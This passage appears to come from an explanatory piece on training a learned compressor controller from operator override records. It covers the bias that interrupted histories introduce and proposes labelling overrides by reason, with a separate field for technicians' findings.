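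Deleting the noise overrides does not help, because all 40 remaining low-speed hours involve a damaged bearing. Orseau and Armstrong similarly warn that removing interrupted histories can introduce its own bias. Labelling the noise hours as healthy reduces the share of faults at low speed to 20%, but the model still treats the operators' response to a fault as a symptom.

A better method is to use the readings from just before each override, when the compressor was still at normal speed in all 25 cases. The engineer can then label each case by what technicians found. Cases that nobody inspected should stay unlabelled, since a noisy compressor may well have a bad bearing.

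### Labels for override records

The engineer can do this only if the record shows why the operator stepped in. Jin, Wang and colleagues distinguish takeovers that prevent a dangerous situation from those that deliberately give the robot practice in a rare one, but their software trains on both in the same way. That is reasonable with one skilled operator and one task. A plant needs at least four labels:

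| Label | Example | Before the learned controller resumes | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Smoke from the motor | Meet all four conditions and return in stages | None until investigators know what happened |
| Maintenance | A technician tests a probe | The technician confirms that the work is finished | Leave out the readings that the work disturbed |
| Preference | Neighbours complain about noise | The reason for the override ends | Give the controller a night-time speed limit, and don't count the override as a fault |
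| Suspected model error | The detector appears to react to a loose probe | An engineer reviews the case while the controller only monitors | Use as a correction if an inspection confirms the error |

The operator could choose a label with one tap when the override begins or, in an emergency, after the danger has passed. Drills need their own label so that a practice override doesn't count as a disagreement.

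The technician's finding belongs in a separate field, because the operator's suspicion may be wrong. The owner can compare the two fields to estimate how often operators were right to overrule the model, which the override rate alone doesn't measure. The comparison misses wrong actions that nobody overrode, so engineers should also inspect a random sample of actions operators let through.
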